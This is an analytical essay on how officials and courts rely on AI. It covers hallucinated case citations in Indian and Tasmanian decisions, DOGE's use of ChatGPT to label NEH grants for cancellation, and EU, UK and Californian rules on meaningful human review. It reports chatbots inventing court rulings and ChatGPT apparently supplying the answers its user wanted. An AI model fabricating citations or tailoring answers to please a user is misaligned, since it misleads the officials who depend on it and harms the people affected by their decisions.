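An invented ruling is one of the easiest AI errors to catch, because an official can look up a ruling in a few minutes without specialist knowledge. At five minutes each, the three rulings in KMG Wires' assessment would have taken 15 minutes to check. A caseworker who doubts an asylum summary, by comparison, may have to search 50 pages of transcript. In the annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues, people whose task was to look for errors caught most of the simple ones, so invented rulings probably get through because nobody looks them up.

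One reason readers don't look up a citation is that it makes the text seem already checked. It names the parties, the court and the year, as a careful writer would. A reader who distrusts unsupported claims may be less wary of one that cites a ruling, and each later reader can assume that an earlier one looked it up. Thyagarajan reports in *Supreme Court sets aside NCLT judgment for relying on hallucinated AI-generated citations* that India's highest court called fake precedents "invisible, insidious and catastrophic".

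Experience with AI can make this worse. In *AI injustice* (Banks, 2026), the legal academic Felicity Bell describes "verification drift", another name for automation complacency. Confirmation bias can also contribute, because an officer who has already decided to add the opening balance has little reason to question chatbot-supplied rulings that support that decision.

Courts have seen many such cases. The *CFLP GenAI Fake Law and Fallout Report* (2025), from UNSW's Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, covers 520 cases from ten countries and territories between January 2023 and September 2025 in which the official record noted suspected or confirmed use of generative AI. The total includes legitimate uses, so it is not a count of invented rulings, and it omits cases in which nobody noticed that AI had been used.

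### Courts that relied on invented rulings

Judges have also issued orders containing AI errors. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) mentions orders that the staff of two US federal judges drafted with generative AI. The orders misquoted state law, attributed fake quotations to defendants and referred to people who had nothing to do with the case. Both judges withdrew them in 2025.

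An Indian company-law tribunal cited invented precedents in an insolvency case that Jammu and Kashmir Bank had brought against Essel Infraprojects. According to Thyagarajan, in *Supreme Court declares zero tolerance to citing fake AI-generated judgments*, the bank swore that its lawyers had not cited them and that they came from the tribunal's own research. An appeal tribunal reviewed the decision without noticing that the precedents were invented. When a judge adds a ruling after the hearing, neither side can check it before the decision, much as KMG Wires had no chance to see the three rulings the tax officer cited.

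In July 2026, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd*, the Supreme Court of India set aside both tribunals' decisions. It declared that a decision relying on precedents invented by AI is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not those precedents affected the result. The court said AI could still assist judges as long as there was a human in the loop at every stage.

The court applied this rule to an official two months later. A customs officer had imposed a penalty of about 425 crore rupees on Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya for declaring natural diamonds as laboratory-grown to pay a lower tariff. The officer signed the penalty on 8 October 2025, two days after the Bombay High Court's warning, and the Gujarat High Court upheld it. In *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India* (2026), Justice Datta explains that the Supreme Court checked each of the officer's citations. Some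 rulings did not exist or had fake references. Others were real but did not contain what the officer claimed, an error that is harder to catch because someone has to read the rulings.

The Supreme Court set the penalty aside without considering whether Gadiya had misdeclared the diamonds, and sent the case to a different officer. LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026) reports that by then the Gujarat High Court had warned of contempt proceedings and quashed a state tax officer's order that relied on AI-generated rulings. If KMG Wires brought its case today, the three invented rulings would probably be enough on their own to get the assessment quashed.

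The Indian rule is much stricter than the English test in *E*, under which a mistake of fact must have played a material part in the reasoning. In India, if a judge relies on five real rulings and one that a chatbot invented, the whole decision is invalid, even if the five real ones would have supported it.

This spares the losing side from proving what influenced the judge, which is rarely possible. It also gives judges and officials a strong reason to check. But it also burdens people who did nothing wrong. If the bank's account is true, the bank had to argue its case again because of the tribunal's research. The Supreme Court limited the delay by giving the tribunal two weeks to issue a new decision, according to *SC Zero Tolerance for AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (2026).

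The rule also covers only invented material that someone presents as a court precedent. An invented football match would probably fall outside it, even if the match influenced a decision far more than a sixth ruling would.

### The Tasmanian parole condition

A parole board in the Australian state of Tasmania relied on invented rulings to restrict what Susan Neill-Fraser could say in public. A jury convicted her in 2010 of murdering her partner, Bob Chappell. She has always maintained her innocence, but all her appeals have failed. She left prison on parole in October 2022 after 13 years.

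In December 2024 the parole board barred Susan Neill-Fraser from claiming in the media, directly or indirectly, that she was innocent or wrongly convicted. Pulse Tasmania's *Parole board lifts media gag order on convicted murderer Susan Neill-Fraser* reports that the Human Rights Law Centre challenged the condition in April 2025. A month later the board replaced it with a broader version that also covered statements through third parties and disputes about her sentence.

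The board's secretary, Ben Hancock, had written a "rationale document" that cited cases of similar conditions elsewhere. The cases did not exist, and the Supreme Court of Tasmania heard that they were "AI hallucinations", according to The Queenslander's *Murderer’s ‘gag order’ lifted after AI error discovered* (2026), a report by the news agency AAP. The board relied on the document when it created the conditions. The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser* reports that Neill-Fraser's lawyer said the document "argued forcefully" for the restriction.

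The evidence of AI use is stronger here than in *KMG Wires*, but it doesn't include a detailed account of how Hancock wrote the document. According to SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026), a blog post that quotes the Human Rights Law Centre, the state accepted that the board had relied on authorities that were "likely" AI hallucinations. The board's members may not have known this. If they didn't, they were trusting their secretary, as the police commanders trusted the colleague who told them about the West Ham match.

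Neill-Fraser's lawyers told the court in August 2026 that the cases did not exist, and the board withdrew the condition that month. On 15 September Justice Stephen Estcourt declared it invalid. The board had not treated Neill-Fraser fairly before imposing it, and the condition was legally unreasonable and too uncertain. The state did not contest any of this.

Those three grounds could stand without the invented cases, so Neill-Fraser might well have won even if the document had cited real ones. The judge may have taken the fake cases into account in finding the condition unreasonable, but because the state conceded, the ruling provides little evidence of whether they would have been enough alone.

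| Decision | Would it have fallen without the invented rulings? |
|---|---|
| KMG Wires' tax assessment | Almost certainly, because of the ignored reply and the missing notice |
| The Essel insolvency decision | The Supreme Court did not need to decide |
| Gadiya's customs penalty | The Supreme Court did not need to decide |
| Neill-Fraser's parole condition | Probably, because of unfairness, unreasonableness and uncertainty |

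Neill-Fraser lived under the restriction for about 20 months, and the missing cases came up in court only after 16 months of litigation. Looking up a ruling takes minutes, but only someone who has seen the citation can do it. Other people on parole may never see the documents behind their conditions, or may be unable to afford a lawyer to check them.

The state's Department of Justice has announced a review of how far AI influenced earlier parole decisions, according to Banks. The government has also commissioned the consultancy KordaMentha to examine the board's governance. Carolino (2026), in *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance*, reports that the consultancy will look into any inaccurate AI material presented to the board, but will not decide whether any individual broke their professional duties. The Supreme Court of Tasmania's guidelines on generative AI,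 which took effect on 21 October 2026, apply to people who produce documents for court proceedings, so they do not seem to cover a secretary's memo to a parole board.

### Whether machine-written text can be an official's own reasons

Officials often have to give reasons for their decisions, partly so that the people affected can tell whether they have grounds for a challenge. The officer reassessing KMG Wires must write what Indian lawyers call a "speaking order", an order that states the reasons for the decision. A chatbot could draft one in seconds. Officials have long signed text written by their staff, so reasons drafted by a chatbot could still count as the officer's own.

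Pasquale gives two replies to the comparison with staff. The first, and weaker, is that a human clerk has some experience of the world and can understand what a decision would do to someone, whereas generative AI only predicts words. But the soundness of an argument about whether an opening balance counts as income doesn't depend on who drafted it, and a clerk can also misunderstand a claimant's life.

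His second reply is that the law sometimes requires officials to think about the material themselves, even when they have help. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister had to consider written submissions about a site that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred. He relied on a summary of the submissions, but Justice Kiefel wrote that "a mere summary of them cannot suffice". The court held that he could have help in finding out what the submissions contained, but had to know their contents and weigh them himself.

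The decision in *Tickner* depended on a statute that gave this duty to the minister personally, so it does not apply to every official. Pasquale also accepts that a minister need not read every page of a very long submission. But *Tickner* suggests that a draft can fairly count as the official's own reasons, even if a machine wrote every sentence, as long as the official knows the important evidence and arguments, has reached a view on them and has checked that the draft expresses that view.

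A chatbot's draft cannot serve as an official's reasons if she made the decision for some other reason. Suppose the benefits official refuses a claim because the score is "high", then asks a chatbot for a refusal letter. The chatbot finds a gap in the claimant's payslips and writes a persuasive paragraph about it. The gap may be a good reason to refuse the claim, but it was not her reason, so a court reading the letter would not be reviewing the decision she actually made.

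Pasquale describes a plan in Nevada that would make it hard to tell the two apart. A Google AI tool would analyse the transcript and documents in an unemployment benefit dispute and draft a ruling, cutting the process from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review the draft and sign it if they agreed. If they disagreed, they would have to revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. Signing would therefore be less trouble than disagreeing. The same incentive led annotators in Beck and colleagues' study to let more errors through.

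An invented ruling is unusually good evidence that part of the reasoning was not the official's own. The officer cited three of them, and cannot have reached a view by studying rulings that don't exist. An accurate AI draft leaves no such evidence, even if the official signed it without reading it. The law professor Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale cites, has considered "thoughtfulness audits" to find out whether officials think about what they sign. He has reservations, because audits cost money and rubber-stamping is hard to define or prove.

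## Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT in the United States

In April 2025 more than 1,400 scholars and organisations in the United States received letters cancelling their grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and philosophy. The letters ended with the name of the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, but staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, had written them, typed his name and sent them. The staff had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel.

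The grants were worth over $100 million. Federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no power to make them. DOGE's staff seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to find reasons for cancellations they already wanted to make, so this may not be the extreme case of automation bias it looks like.

### How DOGE chose the grants

In January 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects. NEH staff went through the grants awarded since Joe Biden took office in 2021 and rated how closely each was connected with those subjects. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality",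 and had sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants".

*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes how Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each project's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and include an explanation, in under 120 characters total. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He copied the answers into a spreadsheet as "DEI rationales" and combined them with the NEH staff's ratings to produce the lists of grants to cancel.

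Asking whether a project relates "at all" to an undefined term invites a yes. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and its rationale merely summarised the project and added "#DEI". It also answered "Yes" for a plan to digitise old Boston Pops concert broadcasts, on the grounds that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT was supplying the answers Fox seemed to want. That may be partly why it gave these answers, but it answered "No" for some projects, including one in which veterans and other West Texans would discuss war literature.

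Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had not looked at the grant applications, which expert panels, NEH staff and an advisory council would normally have reviewed before the agency awarded any money.

Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He noticed that some were weak, and on 1 April he emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project whose rationale made clear it had no DEI component. But he added that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation, and Fox carried out most of the cancellations the next day. DOGE had put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years were kept, mostly for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

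### What the judge decided

McMahon found that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. Congress gave the NEH's chair the power to award them, with the advice of a council, and gave DOGE no role. Trump's orders only allowed DOGE to advise agencies, and government lawyers had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others, and his email to Fox contradicted his testimony.

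She also found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government replied that it does not have to pay for every kind of speech. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), when it upheld limits on what federally funded family-planning projects could do about abortion. But Congress had restricted the funding in *Rust*, whereas it had told the NEH to support work reflecting the country's diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set its own lawful priorities for future grants, but ruled that it may not withdraw existing grants because it dislikes their ideas or because the previous administration awarded them.

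Third, she found that DOGE had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. Fox testified that a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". ChatGPT had labelled a project about Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not the one about West Texas veterans.

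The equal protection finding may be the easiest to attack on appeal, because the labels described a project's subject rather than the grant holder's race or sex. The government denied classifying anyone by a protected characteristic, though McMahon thought the evidence blatantly contradicted this.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. Claims for money owed under a federal grant may have to go to a different court, so the grant holders could win this case and still have to wait for their money.

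It is unclear whether the government has appealed. The day after the ruling, Collins (2026) reported in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* that the White House and the Justice Department had not yet commented. One of the plaintiffs, the American Council of Learned Societies, has its own appeal, but it concerns the closure of NEH offices and programmes (ACLS, 2026).

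### Why blaming ChatGPT failed

In the passage that McMahon quotes, the government's lawyers said that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of the grant descriptions and to inform the rationales. She took this to mean that any discrimination came from ChatGPT and not the government, and she rejected that argument. She wrote that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and used the answers. Neither Fox nor the government had identified any grant that he spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale.

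She compared the argument to that of a lawyer who blames a chatbot for invented rulings in a court filing. Courts have punished lawyers for such filings, and most of those lawyers accepted the punishment.

Fox had also testified that he agreed with several of ChatGPT's classifications, which might have been enough to defeat the argument. But McMahon held more broadly that when the government adopts an AI's classifications as part of an official action, they become the government's own. On that view, an official who copied the labels without thinking about them would be as responsible as one who agreed with them.

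### Whether this was automation bias

Some of what Fox and Cavanaugh did looks like weak automation bias, which comes from not checking the system's output. The grant descriptions were in the same spreadsheet as ChatGPT's answers, so anyone could have seen in a few seconds that the Boston Pops project had little to do with DEI. McMahon found no evidence that either man seriously checked whether the rationales made sense.

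Fox and Cavanaugh do not seem to have cared much whether ChatGPT was right, whereas a person with automation bias wants the right answer and trusts a machine too much to provide it. McDonald understood that the aim was to start with a "clean slate". On the day they first met him, before the ChatGPT review, Cavanaugh sent him a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years and suggested that the government could take back the unspent money. Fox testified that he used ChatGPT "to highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, so he was asking for reasons to cancel it.

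The treatment of grants without a DEI label is stronger evidence. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled because they were marked as DEI. DOGE therefore chose about 420 of the 1,477 grants on its lists, or 28%, without that label. Some of these may never have gone through ChatGPT. But people who trusted ChatGPT's answers too much would have spared the grants it cleared, and McDonald had asked them to spare those grants.

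Fox and Cavanaugh's use of ChatGPT is better described as deliberate delegation than as automation bias. Deliberate delegation here means giving a task to software without intending to check the result, because the result will not change the plan. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the official would have done on learning that the output was wrong. The benefits official who trusts a risk score would presumably approve the claim if a colleague showed her the employer's letter. When McDonald pointed out that some rationales did not support cancellation, Fox and Cavanaugh went ahead anyway.

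ChatGPT's mistakes may have caused a few grants to be cancelled. Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep, so a wrong "Yes" from ChatGPT could have ruled out a project that would otherwise have been kept. But fewer than 3% of the grants were kept, so even perfect answers would probably have saved few of the others. ChatGPT's main contribution was probably speed, since it let two people with no background in the humanities produce a written reason for cancelling each of hundreds of grants within three weeks.

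McDonald did not show automation bias either. He did not know that an AI was involved, and he noticed that some of its rationales were inadequate. Better checking would not have helped, because he had given up the power to act on what he found.

### What accurate labels would have changed

Suppose ChatGPT had labelled every project correctly, using a definition of DEI that everyone accepted. Most of the legal defects would have remained.

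| Legal defect | Would accurate labels have removed it? |
|---|---|
| DOGE had no authority over the grants | No, because Congress gave it no power to cancel them, however carefully it chose |
| Discrimination by viewpoint | No, because DOGE would have targeted the disfavoured view more precisely |
| Discrimination by political association | No, because this depended on which administration had awarded the grant |
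| Discrimination by race, religion or sex | Perhaps in part, if the definition of DEI did not depend on these characteristics |

A more accurate AI would not have mislabelled the Boston Pops project, but DOGE could still have cancelled it as a Biden-era grant. Greater accuracy would only have helped DOGE discriminate more efficiently against projects that did express the views the administration disliked.

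The government argued that the court would have to examine each grant separately to see whether its label was correct. McMahon disagreed, because the harm came from using the label at all, whether or not it was correct, and allowed the grant holders to proceed as a class action. By contrast, an asylum seeker whose AI summary contains a mistake usually has to show what was wrong in their own case.

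The plaintiffs had also argued that cancelling grants in bulk without considering each one was "arbitrary and capricious", a ground for setting aside agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. Careless reliance on AI would have mattered most to this claim, which covers some of the same ground as the English duty of inquiry. But recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that McMahon's court could hear the claim, and she did not decide it. Her ruling therefore offers little guidance for cases where an official has the authority to decide, pursues a lawful aim and honestly trusts a wrong answer from an AI.

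### What officials risk by saying that the machine decided

An official who blames an AI for a decision may make the legal position worse. If Congress gave the decision to an agency's chair, saying that ChatGPT made it amounts to admitting that the chair did not. McMahon applied this reasoning only to the DOGE staff who had displaced McDonald, but it should also apply to ChatGPT, since Congress gave it no authority over the grants either. An official would be in a stronger position if she could truthfully say, and show with evidence, that she considered the AI's answer and reached her own view.

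ChatGPT's rationales mentioned race and sex in plain English, so Fox could see what he was adopting. The ruling does not settle harder cases, such as when a risk score depends on race indirectly, through postcodes for example, without the official knowing. Someone challenging such a score might have to prove that the government meant to discriminate. McMahon did not require that proof here because she found that DOGE had used explicit classifications. Her ruling also does not bind other judges, because she sits in a trial court. The plaintiffs sued Fox and Cavanaugh only in their official capacities, so she did not decide whether an official who relies on AI could personally owe damages.

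Grant holders also can't object to officials' use of AI until they find out about it. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT. McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents, and the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath. The cancellation letter that McMahon quotes mentions the President's agenda and the need to save money, but not DEI or ChatGPT.

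## Laws that turn on whether a human really decided

Congress had given one official the power over humanities grants, so Judge McMahon could ask whether that official had cancelled them. Most people who lose a loan, a benefit or a job have no such statute to rely on. Laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California protect some of them, but the protection depends on how much a human took part in the decision. An employee's signature on the software's output can therefore change a person's rights.

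### Article 22 and the signature

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's own examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

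An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. People are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

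The protections in Article 22 of the GDPR apply only if a decision was solely automated. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the regulator concluded that Article 22 did not apply because officials had reviewed the claims the model selected. If an organisation could avoid the rule just by having someone sign each decision, the rule would protect very few people.

In 2017, EU data protection authorities tried to prevent this by writing that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review", according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). A decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer approves every score without looking into it. But someone has to find out what the reviewer did, and a careful approval looks the same as a careless one from outside the organisation. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts that the researcher Ben Wagner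 called careless approval "quasi-automation" in 2019 and warned that rules written for purely automated decisions miss it.

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator imposed the largest recent penalty for automated decisions, fining Uber €824.99 million for automatically blocking drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers gave low ratings. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, says in its announcement *Automated decisions* (2026) that the decisions were automated because of a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes part of this, saying it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million*. The case did not test whether a human's approval counts as a real decision. The regulator would have had to judge that if an employee had clicked "approve" before each block.

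### When a credit score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman known in court as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but said the details were a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

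If the lender had made the decision, as SCHUFA argued, OQ could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA had not made an automated decision. The lender could not explain the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score could count as an automated decision. CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, takes the three conditions of Article 22 in turn:

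1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
2. **The decision must be solely automated.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically.
3. **It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

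The CJEU concluded that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A loan officer's signature on the refusal does not change this, because the relevant decision was made when SCHUFA calculated the score. The court also said that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so people do not have to invoke it individually. Credit scoring remains lawful if one of the exceptions applies.

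In a later case in February 2025, the CJEU ruled that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Rijo reports that an organisation claiming a trade secret must put the claim to a regulator or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

The SCHUFA ruling is useful to people who cannot prove automation bias. The court relied on a pattern of lenders following the score, which a claimant could in principle establish with statistics. It did not ask whether loan officers trusted the score too much or what they had read. However, it also did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it.

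It is also uncertain whether the ruling covers an organisation that runs its own software. The court stressed that three parties were involved, and reasoned in part that neither company could otherwise give OQ an explanation. A benefits office that produces its own risk scores has the information and makes the decision, so a claimant can ask it about both. But the court also wanted to stop organisations from avoiding Article 22 by treating the score as mere preparation, and a single office can do that as easily as two companies.

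### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The new rules do not apply to earlier decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

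Stricter limits apply to decisions that use special category data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. An organisation needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. Asylum claims contain a lot of this data, so the Home Office has a strong reason to maintain that its caseworkers make the decisions.

The new rules also define the word that caused the trouble in Article 22. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament has thus put into the statute roughly what EU regulators had put into guidance. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, explains what the reviewer should do or have:

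- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement either. The organisation should also record how the human took part. Claimants in most of the earlier cases lacked this evidence.

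Several of these criteria concern what the reviewer could do, and an organisation can satisfy them with a job description and a training course. Only the first and last concern what the reviewer actually does, and neither sets a minimum time. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement without mentioning how long the manager spent or whether they asked the employee about the lateness.

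The guidance may change, since the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO already has reason to doubt that employers meet the test. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, it talked to more than 30 employers about recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight.

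### California's rule on corroboration

California's new law is narrower because it covers only employers. It bans some uses of software outright, such as inferring an employee's legally protected characteristics or predicting and punishing the exercise of legal rights. Its rules on human review apply only to decisions to discipline or dismiss an employee. In 2019 The Verge published a letter in which an Amazon lawyer wrote that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override the system.

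Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. The term covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement. If the employer relies "primarily" on the software's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

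The reviewer may corroborate the decision with personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. But the statute also allows "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS means automated decision system), which could defeat the purpose of corroboration. Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner breaks for 40 minutes and the software records the time as idleness. A reviewer who opens the scanner log will find 40 idle minutes and may conclude that the software was right. The second piece of evidence repeats the error in the first, as it does when a witness picks a mistaken face recognition match from a line-up.

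An earlier version of the bill would have made this harder. It required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature committee analysis. A reviewer who spoke to the warehouse worker would probably have heard about the broken scanner.

Legislators further weakened the bill by removing workers' right to sue for damages, as successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. Only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Legislators also replaced "worker" with "employee" and took out most references to deactivation, so it is doubtful whether the law would help an independent driver whom an app has blocked.

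Dismissed employees do get two things that the claimants in earlier cases would have wanted. First, the employer must tell them in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the output, and must describe the data about them if they ask. Second, in enforcement proceedings, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. This burden applies once someone has shown that the employer used software for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", a phrase that seems to survive from an earlier draft and does not mention dismissals. A court may treat a dismissal as a form of discipline, but an employer could argue otherwise.

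### One reviewer under all three laws

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse company with employees in Germany, England and California uses software that recommends dismissing workers for low productivity. A human resources reviewer handles 1,000 recommendations a year, spends an average of 20 seconds on each, and approves 98% of them. Ordinary employment law may also protect the workers.

The approval rate alone says little about the quality of her review, because it depends on how often the software is wrong.

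| Software's error rate | Wrong recommendations | Most that her 20 rejections could have caught | Fewest wrong dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 80 |

If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer would reject those 20 and approve the other 98%. Someone who rejected 20 recommendations at random would have the same approval rate but would catch, on average, fewer than one of the errors.

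The average review time of 20 seconds is more revealing. At a normal reading speed she can read about 80 words in that time, which may be enough to confirm that a forklift driver's licence has expired but not to understand why someone worked slowly in March. The company might reply that she reviewed some cases carefully. She could have spent eight and a half minutes on each recommendation she rejected, but only if she spent just ten seconds on each of the 980 people she dismissed.

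A German regulator could well call this a token review. Article 22 would then prohibit the dismissals unless an exception applied, and the company would struggle to show that it needed to dismiss people automatically when a manager could have reviewed their cases properly. If an outside firm supplies the productivity scores, the workers could also argue under the SCHUFA ruling that each score is itself the automated decision, because the reviewer follows the scores in almost all cases. The company could answer that she does not draw strongly on a score when she reaches the same result from other evidence, but she has little time to look at other evidence.

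In England, she has the authority to reject a recommendation and sometimes does so before it takes effect. She may also have had good training. She would probably still fail the ICO's last criterion, because she can hardly consider the relevant data in 20 seconds. The dismissals would then count as automated, but the company could keep making them with the required safeguards if no special category data were involved.

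Under these rules, a worker in England is better off if nobody meaningfully reviewed the dismissal, because the worker can then contest it and ask for a human to intervene. If the company persuades the regulator that the 20-second review was meaningful, the worker loses those rights. A private company might do better to admit that the process is automated and provide the safeguards. That admission is riskier for a public body, because a court may find that an official had to exercise the power personally.

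In California, the company seems to rely primarily on the software, so the reviewer must corroborate each dismissal. If she reads only the recommendation, the company breaks the law. If she also opens the productivity log and sees that its figures match the recommendation, the company may have complied, since the statute sets no minimum review time and allows her to use the same data as the software.

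| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings the rule into play | A solely automated decision, including one with only a token review | No meaningful human involvement | The employer relies primarily on the software |
| Likely view of 20-second reviews | Token | Not meaningful | Acceptable if the reviewer corroborates the output, perhaps from the same data |
| Consequence of failing the test | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Usually allowed with safeguards | The employer may not use the output and faces a $500 penalty |

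The California penalty could still encourage better reviews. If a proper review takes 15 minutes and the reviewer costs $60 an hour, the review costs $15. A company that cares only about money would pay for it if the chance of a $500 penalty for skipping it were above 3%. Without lawsuits from workers, that chance depends on how many cases the Labor Commissioner and prosecutors take up.

### Whether the law should require a human at all

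Hannah Ruschemeier and Lukas Hondrich argue that automation bias undermines the legal line between human and automated decisions. If a reviewer follows the software whenever its output seems confident, the workers whose cases she reviews get much the same decisions as workers whose cases are fully automated, but only the second group is protected by Article 22. Giving the reviewer more authority would not help if she does not use it.

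The experiments support this only in part. Most of the pilots in the engine-fire study followed a false alert, but the annotators who checked company reports caught most of the simple errors. So a human review can differ greatly from an automated decision when the errors are easy to see. The argument is strongest for errors that take specialist knowledge or long reading to find. One answer would be to give people rights over any decision that software strongly influences, whoever signs it. The SCHUFA ruling partly does this.

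In a 2022 article, Ben Green objects to oversight rules more broadly, arguing that people cannot reliably do what the rules require and that the rules make flawed tools look legitimate. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, as the Home Office does with its asylum tools. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that it suits the task and that any human oversight works in practice. The public would also have a say in whether to approve the tool.

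Weak oversight rules can also harm reviewers. SmarterArticles cites researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs a crash. A reviewer with 20 seconds per case gets the blame for a wrongful dismissal, although the company chose the software and set her workload.

But an institution that approves a tool sees average results, so it would not notice one broken scanner. Institutions also make mistakes, as when the Home Office kept using its interview tool after its own checks had found many faulty summaries. Green's proposal would therefore work better alongside a way to correct individual cases.

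In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticize lawmakers who worry about an algorithm's weaknesses and simply add a human, as if the human's strengths would fill the gaps. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A human and a machine working together create problems that neither has alone, such as automation complacency. Crootof, Kaminski and Price take no side on whether humans or algorithms should decide, and say they generally disagree about it.

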